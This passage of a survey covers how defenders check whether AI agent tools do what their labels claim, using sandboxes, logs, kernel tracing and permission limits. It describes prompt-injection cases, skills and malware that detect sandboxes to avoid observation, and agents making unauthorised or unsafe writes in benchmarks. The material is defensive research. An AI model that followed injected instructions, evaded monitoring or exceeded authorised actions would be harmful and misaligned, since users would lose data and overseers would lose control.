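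*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) also reports that execution helped, in a test on 140 skills. A model that saw only a skill's contents caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With evidence from a sandbox run, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Adding fixed code rules raised the number caught to 68. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the one that judged the skills, ran them in the sandbox, and its comments were part of the evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model having read the skills.

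*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports a perfect score for its system, mcp-sec-audit, but that score means little. Five of the nine deliberately vulnerable servers in the test received the same risk score, 60.7, even though one had outdated libraries and another imitated a well-known name. This shared risk score may reflect something that many servers do, such as starting a process. The test included no harmless servers, so there is no way to tell.

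Similar systems for ordinary software packages are older. According to *Pack-A-Mal* (2025), the Open Source Security Foundation's sandbox installs, imports and executes each package while logging its connections, files and commands. *DySec* (2025) traces only the installation. It classified 14,271 Python packages with 96 percent accuracy. It also flagged 11 packages that the public collection classed as safe, and six of them proved malicious. Tracing the installation would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because its added line ran only when somebody sent an email.

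### From malice to mismatches

Most of these systems look for theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. They would probably all approve the profile lookup, because updating an access time does no obvious harm. Two other projects come closer to testing whether a tool's label is accurate.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, which plants different markers in files, settings and arguments and looks for them in the tool's output. The researchers also compared servers' declared abilities with their observed network activity. Of 33 projects, 14 declared network abilities that the test never triggered, while four used the network without declaring it. One of the four tried to contact an outside host that supports web browsers. The researchers caution that their classifier may have misread some labels, so the four are leads to follow up.

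SandScope also uses labels to decide which tools to test. To avoid damage, it skips tools whose names or descriptions contain words such as "delete", "write" or "execute". This precaution makes sense when a server isn't fully isolated, as is the case for ordinary MCP servers in SandScope unless the tester adds isolation. On a disposable machine it is unnecessary, and it leaves the tools with the most powerful declared effects untested.

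Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tested whether a tool's arguments could give it access to files beyond those its label and launch settings justify. One case was `git_add` in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that keeps the history of a project folder. The tool should select files from that folder for the next saved version. The researchers planted fake credentials outside the folder, gave `git_add` their path and then called another tool that displays the selected changes. The second tool's response included the credentials. When they repeated the test in a sandbox that allowed only the justified access, `git_add` still worked on an ordinary file but failed on the credentials. Anthropic has since fixed the tool.

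They confirmed 150 such cases this way, 136 of them by finding the planted credentials in a response. Checking responses rarely detects hidden writes, which need not appear in any response. In a separate case, the server `mcp-architect` accepted a project ID that made it write a file outside its storage folder, and the researchers note that detecting this requires examining the files themselves. *Agent Smith in Action* uses sandboxes to check reports from code analysis, and counts a report as confirmed only after a person has reproduced the effect.

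Getting the software to run is a major obstacle. Of the 13,526 servers collected for Connor, only 1,802 were self-contained Python or JavaScript servers that ran without additional configuration. SandScope completed a basic scan of 35 of 91 projects. The others failed to build, start or respond in time, often because they needed a password or lacked a component. Sandbox results therefore describe the servers that are easiest to run.

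### How many runs are enough

Suppose a hidden effect occurs on a fraction *p* of calls, and the tester draws inputs independently from the same mix that the tool will receive in use. The chance that *n* runs all miss the effect is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the effect occurs on 1 percent of calls, 100 runs miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and 300 runs miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tester usually doesn't know the probability *p* that a call produces the effect. But if *n* runs show no effect, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

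| Runs without the effect | Chance of missing a 1% effect | 95% upper bound on the effect's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 3,000 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for very few runs, so the top two rows use the exact formula. A single clean run rules out almost nothing. Even 300 clean runs are modest evidence for a frequently used tool, since an effect with a rate just below the 1 percent bound could still occur almost 100 times in 10,000 calls.

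More runs are practical for some tools. SandScope's median scan took 3.2 seconds, so 300 scans would take about 16 minutes. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill because an agent has to read and follow the instructions, so 300 runs would take almost 13 hours.

Repeating one call 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent tests. If the tool's behaviour depends only on its argument, repeatedly looking up customer 4711 reveals little more than doing it once.

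### Tools that wait for the right conditions

The calculation also requires the test conditions to match those of real use. A tool that starts deleting records on 1 January will pass any number of tests in December. The estimated rate of zero is correct for December but wrong from 1 January onward.

If a tool leaks data for only one of 50,000 customers, 300 random lookups have about a 0.6 percent chance of including that customer. The 1 percent bound still holds as an average over all customers, but the tool leaks that customer's data every time it looks them up.

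Restoring the machine from a snapshot after every call makes the runs independent, but it also erases any counter the tool keeps. A tool that misbehaves on every tenth call would never reach the tenth. Testers therefore need some long sessions without a reset, as well as many short ones.

*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) describes malicious software that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine or under observation, then crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program. Such a tool never misbehaves in the sandbox but may do so every time on a user's machine, so more runs in the same sandbox don't help. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can also include instructions for the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox. Tools that aren't malicious can also behave differently under test. For example, a developer may switch off usage reports during automated testing, which would hide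 an undeclared transfer of data.

Testers can make such triggers more likely to fire by moving the clock forward, adding realistic files and accounts, and removing signs of the sandbox. If the source code is available, they can read it for conditions worth testing. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) uses a model to profile each skill's risks, then prepares whatever a hidden behaviour might need. In one example, a file-organising skill sends certain files away for "review". It does nothing suspicious in an empty folder, so the tester adds a file of fake login details.

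A sandbox run may not reveal a tool's malicious behaviour even to testers who know what to look for. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a model write malicious skills, each with a specified behaviour, and kept those that displayed it in a sandbox. They verified the behaviour in 94.5 percent of the skills with malicious code but only 75.8 percent of those with malicious instructions. Some of the failures may have been badly written skills, but malicious instructions are evidently harder to catch in a sandbox, because they take effect only if an agent chooses to follow them.

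SkillDetonate caught 87 percent of the real malicious skills it was tested on. Most of its misses came from the same difficulty, because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. In other cases, the attacker's server no longer existed, or the skill needed an account that the sandbox lacked. Testers can call an MCP tool directly so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's choice, but then they can't see what a poisoned description would make an agent do with its other tools.

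### Why an emulated tool can't expose a false label

Some test environments simulate tools instead of running them. In ToolEmu, a system from 2024, a language model uses a tool's specification to make up a plausible result for each call. Researchers don't have to set up dozens of services, and they can see how an agent would behave with a bank account or a door lock without risking either.

Emulation can't test whether a tool's label is accurate, because the emulator bases its results on that label. *PhGPO* (2026) describes a similar emulator that receives the task, the user's request, recent calls, and the tool's name, description and arguments, but not its code. Suppose one tool only looks up a customer, and another with the same label also deletes the record. The emulator receives the same text for both, so it produces the same results apart from random variation. It will normally show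 a successful lookup, and if it does invent a deletion, that is no evidence about either tool.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) warns that emulators based on language models invent facts and lose track of earlier changes, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) is a benchmark for how well they predict a tool's results. Even an emulator that followed every description perfectly would reproduce the false ones. It can still be useful for finding out whether an agent acts carelessly with tools that work as described.

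A simulation based on observations of the real tool is somewhat better. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The simulated responses were much closer to the real ones than a baseline's were. But a simulation can match every response and still omit a change that the real tool makes without reporting it.

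### Services that nobody can copy

Many tools, including all those in Trofimov and Novikov's census, run only on their provider's computers, which a tester can't snapshot. The tester can still test the live service. *Exposed by Design* (2026) did this for 414 of 640 confirmed servers, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. But such a test can observe only what the service returns or what the tester can look up afterwards, and if a tool secretly deletes data, the test will delete real data.

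When a tester can't run all of a tool in a sandbox, they can often still run part of it. For example, an MCP server on the user's machine may pass requests to a remote service, and the tester can run that server in a sandbox and record what it sends. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a setup like this, which logs outgoing requests from servers that connect to services like Notion and email. If it could read the encrypted request, this setup could have exposed `postmark-mcp` on the first test email, because the request to Postmark would have contained the attacker's address. Lan and Xiao replace missing applications with stand-ins, such as a fake Gmail command that records what a skill tries to do. Neither method shows what the real service does with a request.

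Some providers offer test accounts with invented customers and play money. A tester can call the tool there and compare the account's contents before and after. But the provider decides whether the test account runs the same code as a paying customer's, and it also supplies the screens and queries the tester uses to check the result. The service could also pass customer data to an advertising partner without changing anything in the account, so the comparison would not reveal it.

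In a *dry run*, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes an experimental system in which a dry-run write returns a preview and a separate ledger confirms that nothing was written. The ledger is needed because a preview alone doesn't prove that the dry run changed nothing. The preview also doesn't prove that the real call would do only what it lists. Users of a hosted service usually get only the preview.

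A preview can be incomplete even when its developer meant it to be accurate, because the program often returns it before reaching the code that makes the changes. If the profile lookup had a dry-run mode, its developer might write "would return the name and email address" and forget `last_access`, as in the description. A tester who has a test account can make the real call on it and compare the result with the preview, which would catch this mistake if the account displays the access time.

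## Establishing effects from logs and changes of state

A sandbox test covers only the calls a tester thought to make, usually on invented data. Once a tool is in use, its operator can record what it does with real arguments, accounts and dates. An *effect log* is a record of what a call changed, kept by something other than the tool. Keeping one doesn't require the tool's source code or an accurate label, but it does require someone to control the system where the change happens.

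### Who can record what

Most of the systems around a tool already keep records, or an administrator can turn on logging. These records could include, for example, the hidden update that `query_user_profile` makes to `last_access`.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains for the profile lookup | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system trace | The owner of the machine that runs the server | The server process sent data to the database | Which row changed |
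| Database change log | The database administrator | The old and new values of `last_access` | Which agent's call caused the change |
| Cloud audit log, if the database is in the cloud | The cloud provider | The operation, the account and the parameters | Often, changes to individual items |
| Network record | The network administrator | The time and size of a connection to the database | The contents, if encrypted |

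Only the database change log is sure to show the update. But that log would not show what `postmark-mcp` did, because the package secretly copied outgoing emails without changing any local data. An operator therefore needs to know roughly what kind of effect to expect before choosing what to record.

### Tools that report changes they didn't make

A tool's own result doesn't count as an effect log, because the code that is supposed to make the change also produces the result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools from four agent benchmarks. For most of the tools, the audit involved listing the changes described in the documentation, calling the tool in a fresh environment and comparing the state before and after.

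MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark makes the change. The benchmark's paper describes this as a deliberate simplification, but the agent can't see the paper. The grader treats the tool's message as evidence that the change was made. The published success rates on tasks that require a change, which range from 0 to 71 percent across 12 models, therefore measure only whether the models sent a suitable request.

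In another benchmark, AgentDojo, a car rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but includes it in the success message. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools behave differently from their documentation. These tools are simulated, so the rate may not apply to real ones.

Comparing states can also miss defects. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in tools, their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the checker had a suitable rule, but none of its test calls triggered the defect.

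### Grading agents by the final state

Some benchmarks inspect the state directly instead of relying on a tool's report. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark with 750 tasks in nine simulated consumer apps, checks the databases for both the changes the user requested and unexpected ones. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Its evaluator compares database snapshots from before and after each task, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming to have sent an email. Harmful changes, such as deleting protected messages, receive negative scores. With extra instructions about the services, agents succeeded at 39 to 64 percent of ordinary tasks and had unsafe action rates of 7 to 33 percent.

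A grader that checks only for the requested outcome misses whatever else the agent did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the writes that the user has authorised, and the benchmark calculates

collateral damage = W \ A,

in which W is the set of writes the agent made and A is the set of authorised ones. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series, the goal check passes but W contains an unauthorised write. In 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2 percent had at least one such write, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. When the request was clear, the share among successful runs was 4.1 percent. The models included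 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

The formula resembles Shi and colleagues' condition for undeclared effects, but it compares the changes with the user's permission instead of the label. The benchmark builds W from the agent's tool calls and leaves out calls to tools that it classes as reads. This is safe when the benchmark's designers wrote the tools. If a real tool labeled read-only made a hidden write, W would omit that write, while a comparison of complete snapshots would include it.

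A grader that inspects the state can still compare it with an incorrect target. In tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the documentation for `refuel_data` requires a phone line to be active before a customer can buy more data, but the check is disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The grader gave every run full marks, but failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses this sequence, so the result doesn't show that the defect affected any published score.

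### What "read-only" means in a cloud log

AWS records calls to its services in a log named CloudTrail, in which many entries have a field called `readOnly`. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines this field by the operation, with `DescribeTrails` as an example of a read-only operation and `DeleteTrail` as an example of a write. A company therefore can't use the field alone to find out which of an agent's calls changed something. In a sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, a user's call to update something that didn't exist failed, but the entry still has `readOnly: false`.

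Google Cloud also uses a declared class. According to its *API Gateway audit logging*, a log entry's category depends on the type of permission the method requires, such as `ADMIN_READ` or `ADMIN_WRITE`. In both companies' logs, the mark is another label, though the cloud provider supplies it instead of the tool's author.

Providers can misclassify calls. `DescribePackage`, which looks up a software package in an AWS repository, once had `readOnly: false`, and AWS agreed to correct it after a customer asked why. That mistake only added an unnecessary entry to the customer's filtered log. Marking a call that makes a change as read-only would be worse, because a customer who filters out read-only calls would never see the change.

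Other fields in a log entry contain better evidence. In one of AWS's examples, a user starts two virtual machines, and the entry lists each machine's previous state as "stopped" and its current state as "pending". This information comes from the service that makes the change, not from the tool that requested it. It also shows that the machines had not finished starting when AWS made the entry.

Logs miss many changes. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record *data events* by default. These include storing or deleting individual files and database items, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* Under CloudTrail's default settings, a tool could therefore delete a customer's files without leaving a log entry. CloudTrail entries can also arrive late and out of order, and they omit a call's parameters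 if these exceed 100 KB. Google Cloud doesn't log some methods because doing so would cost too much or be of little use.

### Attempts, effects and observations

An agent often has to decide what to do next before any log is available. Trofimov and Novikov, whose census of MCP hints appears in the same paper, model this situation by separating three kinds of event:

- attempt(*a*, *ℓ*): the agent's software makes attempt *a* at an operation *ℓ*, such as paying an invoice.
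- externalize(*a*, *e*): the attempt produces an effect *e* in the outside world.
- observe(*a*, *s*): the software learns the outcome *s*, which is confirmed, failed or unknown.

The effect either happened or it didn't. "Unknown" describes only what the caller knows. In their example, an agent pays an invoice and the acknowledgement gets lost:

1. attempt(*a*₁, pay_invoice): the agent calls the payment tool.
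2. externalize(*a*₁, *e*₁): the payment goes through.
3. observe(*a*₁, unknown): no acknowledgement arrives.
4. attempt(*a*₂, pay_invoice): the agent tries again.
5. externalize(*a*₂, *e*₂): a second payment goes through.

The tool did its advertised job both times. The retry would have been correct if the first payment had failed. But the agent's software has the same information whether that payment failed or succeeded, so it can't react correctly in both cases.

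| Reaction to the unknown outcome | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The invoice is paid twice | Correct |
| Assume success and continue | Correct | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Request a refund and abandon the order | Correct | The refund has no payment behind it |
| Abandon the order without a refund | The money is gone | Correct |

Knowing the usual failure rate helps an operator choose the less harmful mistake but doesn't prevent mistakes. Suppose 50 of 10,000 payments end without an acknowledgement, and 40 of those 50 went through. Always retrying causes 40 double payments, while never retrying leaves 10 invoices unpaid.

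In a conventional transaction across several databases, an unknown outcome is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol to settle it. A third-party tool runs no such protocol. If the acknowledgement of a payment is lost, waiting longer doesn't help, and the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to resolve it. The tool could let the caller check the payment's status, or give each operation an identifier so that a retry returns the original outcome instead of paying again. It could also offer a refund function that first checks whether the payment happened.

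MCP provides little of this. A server can use `idempotentHint` to declare that a retry is safe, but the annotations have no field for an operation's identifier. In November 2025, MCP added experimental *tasks*, in which the server returns a handle that the client can use to check progress. If the client loses the connection before it receives the handle, it still doesn't know whether the operation began.

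A log kept outside the tool can sometimes establish what the tool did. If the payment appears on the company's bank statement, the agent shouldn't pay again. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the bank may not have processed the payment yet.

Trofimov and Novikov leave false declarations, such as a wrong promise that retries are safe, out of their model.

### Tracing agents through the operating system

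The operating system is a good place to record the effects of tools that run on the user's machine, since a program needs it to open a file or a network connection. Several recent systems do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system's core.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both an agent's exchanges with its model and the system events that follow. It links the two by checking whether the agent started the process behind the event, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. A second model then reads the combined trace. In one test, a web page tricked an agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. Tracing slowed three coding tasks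 by 2.9 percent on average. The paper presents only case studies, so AgentSight has no published detection rate.

These clues fail when an effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which the agent did not start, later runs the script and opens a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe attaches an identifier to each exchange with the model and passes it on to the files and connections the agent touches. The scheduler picks up the identifier when it opens the script, so an investigator can trace the connection back to the original exchange.

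AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5 to 8.0 percent, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 percent for AgentSight on the same machine. The evidence that it works is that it traced two staged attacks. Identifiers can spread too widely, because every process that reads a marked file inherits one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the resulting links are false or missing. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a narrower system that uses four fixed rules to track which processes read and wrote which files, without trying to infer what the model intended.

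### What a monitor gains from seeing effects

The largest direct test comes from King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks, some of which involved altering the code of real MCP servers. They then ran ten detectors on each session, using the tool labels and conversation, the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), or both.

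The researchers report each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the ten detectors for five of the twelve types of attack:

| Attack | Labels and conversation | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
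| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Injecting a shell command | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

The first row is the closest to an undeclared effect. The credential read and the log write don't appear in the conversation, so detectors that couldn't see system calls did little better than guessing. The attack in the last row only manipulates text and leaves no distinctive system calls, so the conversation is more informative than the system calls.

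Detectors must also catch attacks unlike those in their training data. When King and colleagues withheld whole families of attacks from training, XGBoost, a standard detector, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 when it also had the labels and conversation. Adding system calls to the labels and conversation helped all ten detectors, though three did best with system calls alone. The choice of detector matters as much as the data. Falco, a popular program that looks for suspicious system calls on servers, scored only 0.57 with its default rules.

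These scores probably overstate somewhat how well system calls reveal attacks. A session counted as malicious only if the attack left a specified sign in the recorded evidence, and for many attacks that sign was a pattern of system calls. An operator also can't work out from AUROC how many false alarms to expect per day. King and colleagues did not give different labels to tools with the same effects, so their experiment doesn't show whether a monitor with good evidence would overrule a false label. Four of the ten detectors received only counts and other numbers, which a tool's wording could hardly influence.

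### Classifying a tool from its past calls

An operator can use records of many calls to write a better label. *CAREFUL-Bench* mentions Contract2Tool, a system that infers a tool's preconditions, effects and risks from its schema, its documentation and traces from before and after calls. The documentation can fill in effects that have not occurred yet, but a false description can also influence the result.

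An operator who uses only the records has to separate a tool's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. A simple measure is

excess = P(change | call) − P(change | no call),

with both probabilities taken over periods of the same length. Suppose a customer's `last_access` value changes within one second of 990 out of 1,000 profile lookups, but in only 5 of 1,000 comparable seconds without a lookup. The excess is 98.5 percentage points, so the lookup almost certainly causes the change. If the customer's loyalty points change in 12 and 11 of those seconds, the lookup probably has nothing to do with it.

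The seconds without a call have to resemble the seconds with one in other ways too. If agents mostly look up customers who are placing an order, the ordering system will change the same rows at the same time, and its changes will look like effects of the lookup.

A single deletion is enough to classify a tool as destructive if the operator knows the tool caused it. A record that shows no changes is much weaker evidence that a tool is read-only, and the 3/*n* bound for sandbox runs applies to it under the same conditions. The count *n* has to restart whenever the tool's code changes, and the operator of a remote tool may not notice the change.

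### Matching changes to calls

Establishing a tool's effects from logs and changes of state depends on knowing which call caused which change. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated set of processes, with its own tracer. To check that this kept sessions separate, they ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and found that none of the 8,240 recorded events contained another session's marker.

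This method assigns events to a session but not to a particular call. If an agent sends two calls to the same server at once, one process may handle both, and the trace won't show which call led to a deletion. The host could avoid this by making the calls one at a time, but that is slower. The server could attach an identifier to every database command, but then the log is reliable only if the server, which the log is supposed to check, labels its commands correctly. CloudTrail entries contain a request ID that matches the service's response, but that response goes to the MCP server, which doesn't have to pass the ID on to the agent.

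The container method also excludes agents built into code editors and desktop applications, where many people use MCP. King and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the tracer, but it runs in the same container as the tools, so a malicious tool might be able to disable it.

### Effects that are out of reach or too late

When a tool runs on another company's computers, the user's own logs contain little more than a request and a response. *MCPShield* (2026) points out that usually only people who host the server themselves can trace the call itself. If the effect reaches a system the user can inspect, such as a bank account, the user can look for it there. A call can also affect people whose actions no log records. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. The company's records show that it withdrew the offer, but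 not what the supplier did.

Delayed effects are hard to detect and to trace to a tool, even on systems the user controls. A monitor that compares snapshots taken just before and just after a call will miss a deletion that the tool schedules for midnight. Checking again the next morning would reveal the deletion, but by then many other programs will have changed the same data.

An effect log also can't prevent the first harmful call, because it records effects only after they happen. The sooner somebody or something reads it, the more it can limit the damage. If an agent makes 20 calls a minute and the log arrives five minutes late, about 100 more calls can go through before a monitor reacts. Stopping the agent then may still save most of a database if the tool deletes one old record per call, but even an immediate alert is too late if the tool has emailed a confidential contract to a stranger.

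## Restricting a tool to the effects it declares

An operator can block a tool's undeclared effects without finding out whether its label is true. The method is to apply *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. If a tool is described as reading sales figures, the operator gives it an account that can read sales figures and do nothing else.

The definition of a mismatch from Shi and colleagues shows when this works. Let P be the set of effects that the systems around the tool permit. The effects that actually occur are then Ψ_act ∩ P, and if P ⊆ Ψ_claim,

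Ψ_act ∩ P ⊆ Ψ_claim.

If a tool's permissions cover only the effects it declares, it can't have an undeclared effect, whatever its code contains. In practice, permissions are seldom that narrow. Approving a tool on a local MCP server doesn't limit which folders the tool can open, according to Huang and colleagues. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a host that accepts a server also accepts every tool the server offers, including any it adds later.

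### What each limit stops

The limits below are what Model Context Protocol would call contracts rather than hints. Most of them take effect when the code attempts an action, so they don't depend on how the tool describes itself.

| Limit | Mismatches it can stop | Mismatches it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Database role that can only read | State mutation in the database, and undeclared or misclaimed functions that write there | Data leakage, changes outside the database, very heavy queries |
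| Credential for a few operations of one service | Undeclared or misclaimed functions, state mutation and leakage that need other operations | The same mismatches within the permitted operations |
| Access to one folder, without writing | State mutation and misclaimed deletion on the disk, undeclared searches of other folders | Leakage of files in that folder, changes in remote services |
| Connections to listed destinations only | Undeclared functions and leakage that need another destination | Leakage through a listed destination, all local changes |
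| Rules on each call's name and arguments | Effects visible in the arguments, such as `DROP TABLE` | Anything the code does after accepting an ordinary call |

Preventing resource overconsumption requires separate limits, such as a maximum running time or amount of memory. None of these measures helps with overclaimed functionality, the most common type of mismatch, because there is no effect to block. They don't clarify ambiguous descriptions either, but they do restrict what a tool that "processes" files can do to those files.

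### A read-only report that writes and leaks

Suppose a company installs a tool called `monthly_sales`. Its label describes a read-only report on sales and customers, with a chart drawn by an outside service. But its code also changes a `last_reported` date in the customer table and tries to send the customers' email addresses to two places.

The administrator creates a PostgreSQL role that can read the tables `orders` and `customers` but can't write to any table. The administrator also blocks all network traffic from the server except to the database and the chart service.

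| What the code attempts | What the limits permit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders and customers | Reading both tables | Succeeds |
| Update `last_reported` | No writing | Fails |
| Send the email addresses to an unlisted host | No connection | Fails |
| Send the email addresses to the chart service with the sales figures | Any data to this host | Succeeds |

PostgreSQL rejects the hidden write with the error "permission denied for table customers". The user may still get the report if the code handles that error, or may see an error message if it doesn't. Either way, the table is unchanged, and the administrator can see from the error in the database log that the label is wrong. The profile lookup that updates `last_access` would fail in the same way, so this method also catches tools that were mislabeled by accident.

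The restriction has to apply to the database account the tool uses. Waghmare and Sufi warn in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that allowing only `SELECT` queries is not enough. PostgreSQL has a read-only setting for sessions, but the tool's code can switch it off. Even an account without write permission can change data by calling a function that runs with the rights of the function's owner, so the administrator has to check which functions the account may call.

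The leak succeeds because the network limit restricts where data goes, not what it contains. Removing the role's access to the email column would stop the leak, because the tool could no longer read the addresses. But a tool for emailing customers needs their addresses. `postmark-mcp` had to contact Postmark to send any email, and Postmark's servers would have delivered the hidden copies too, so a network limit that allowed only Postmark would not have blocked them.

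Tracking the data itself could help. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trusted it is. The system refuses a tool call if any argument breaks the tool's policy, and results inherit the restrictions of the data used to produce them. This would stop an agent from passing private data directly to the chart service, but it would not stop `monthly_sales`, which receives only a month as its argument and reads the addresses inside its own code.

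### Policies for each call

A per-call policy is easier to add because it doesn't require control of the tool's database or network. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that measured mismatches, built *Progent*, which allows or forbids calls by tool name and arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model turns this request into a policy that permits only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether

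A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows. If the condition holds, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. If not, as here, the change needs approval. One of the emails turns out to contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks that call because no rule allows `send_email`, and a model that fell for the instruction could not add such a rule without approval.

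Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The agents used GPT-4o, which is now old, and every policy expansion was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of the updates needed approval.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. The model that writes the policy reads those names and descriptions, so a convincing false one gets the tool onto the list of allowed tools. Rules written by people who knew more about the tools cut the failure rate to zero. Even a perfect Progent policy would not prevent the hidden write in `monthly_sales`, because the call itself is what the user wants.

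*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with required labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. In the paper's example, an agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. A policy based on the labels could block private data from reaching any tool that writes to external systems. It could also require certain calls, allow others without a prompt, and ask the user about the rest.

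Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for formal models. The checker searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found leaks only when the model had no policies. The researchers have not yet run the approach with real tools, so they have not measured its overhead or how much usefulness is lost. The guarantee assumes that the labels are true. Doshi and colleagues accept that assumption for a company's own tools, and suggest trusted vendors or certification for other tools.

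### Blocking calls that are hard to reverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, block a call unless they can find a way to undo it. A person first writes down how each tool's change can be reversed, if at all. Before a call that changes something, POLAR looks for a sequence π of undo steps and gives it the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

An exact inverse can score 1, and an irreversible effect scores 0. A step that only compensates for the change scores w(1 − loss), where w is the author's confidence in the entry. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for a cancellation fee, the score is 0.855, above the threshold of 0.80.

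The researchers tested POLAR on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest did worse. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked calls there to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request.

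It isn't clear that the analysis of reversibility contributed anything. In one variant, Kang and colleagues removed every undo relation that applied to the airline, so POLAR refused nearly all changes. That variant gained 0.087 points over an unguarded agent, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. POLAR uses the handwritten entries instead of the tool's code, so it can approve an irreversible call if whoever wrote the entry overlooked the relevant effect.

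### Holding effects back until the task is settled

Other systems let the agent work but delay the consequences. They combine *staging*, which holds an effect back; *rollback*, which restores a saved state; and *compensation*, which offsets an effect with a second action, such as a refund.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

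They tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a step had failed or the agent had chosen another plan. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400. All 500 emails that should have gone out did. But when the researchers deliberately gave Atomix the wrong class for the email tool, it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. Atomix takes the class from an *adapter*, a short piece of code written for each tool. If the person who writes it relies on a false description, the adapter will contain the same error.

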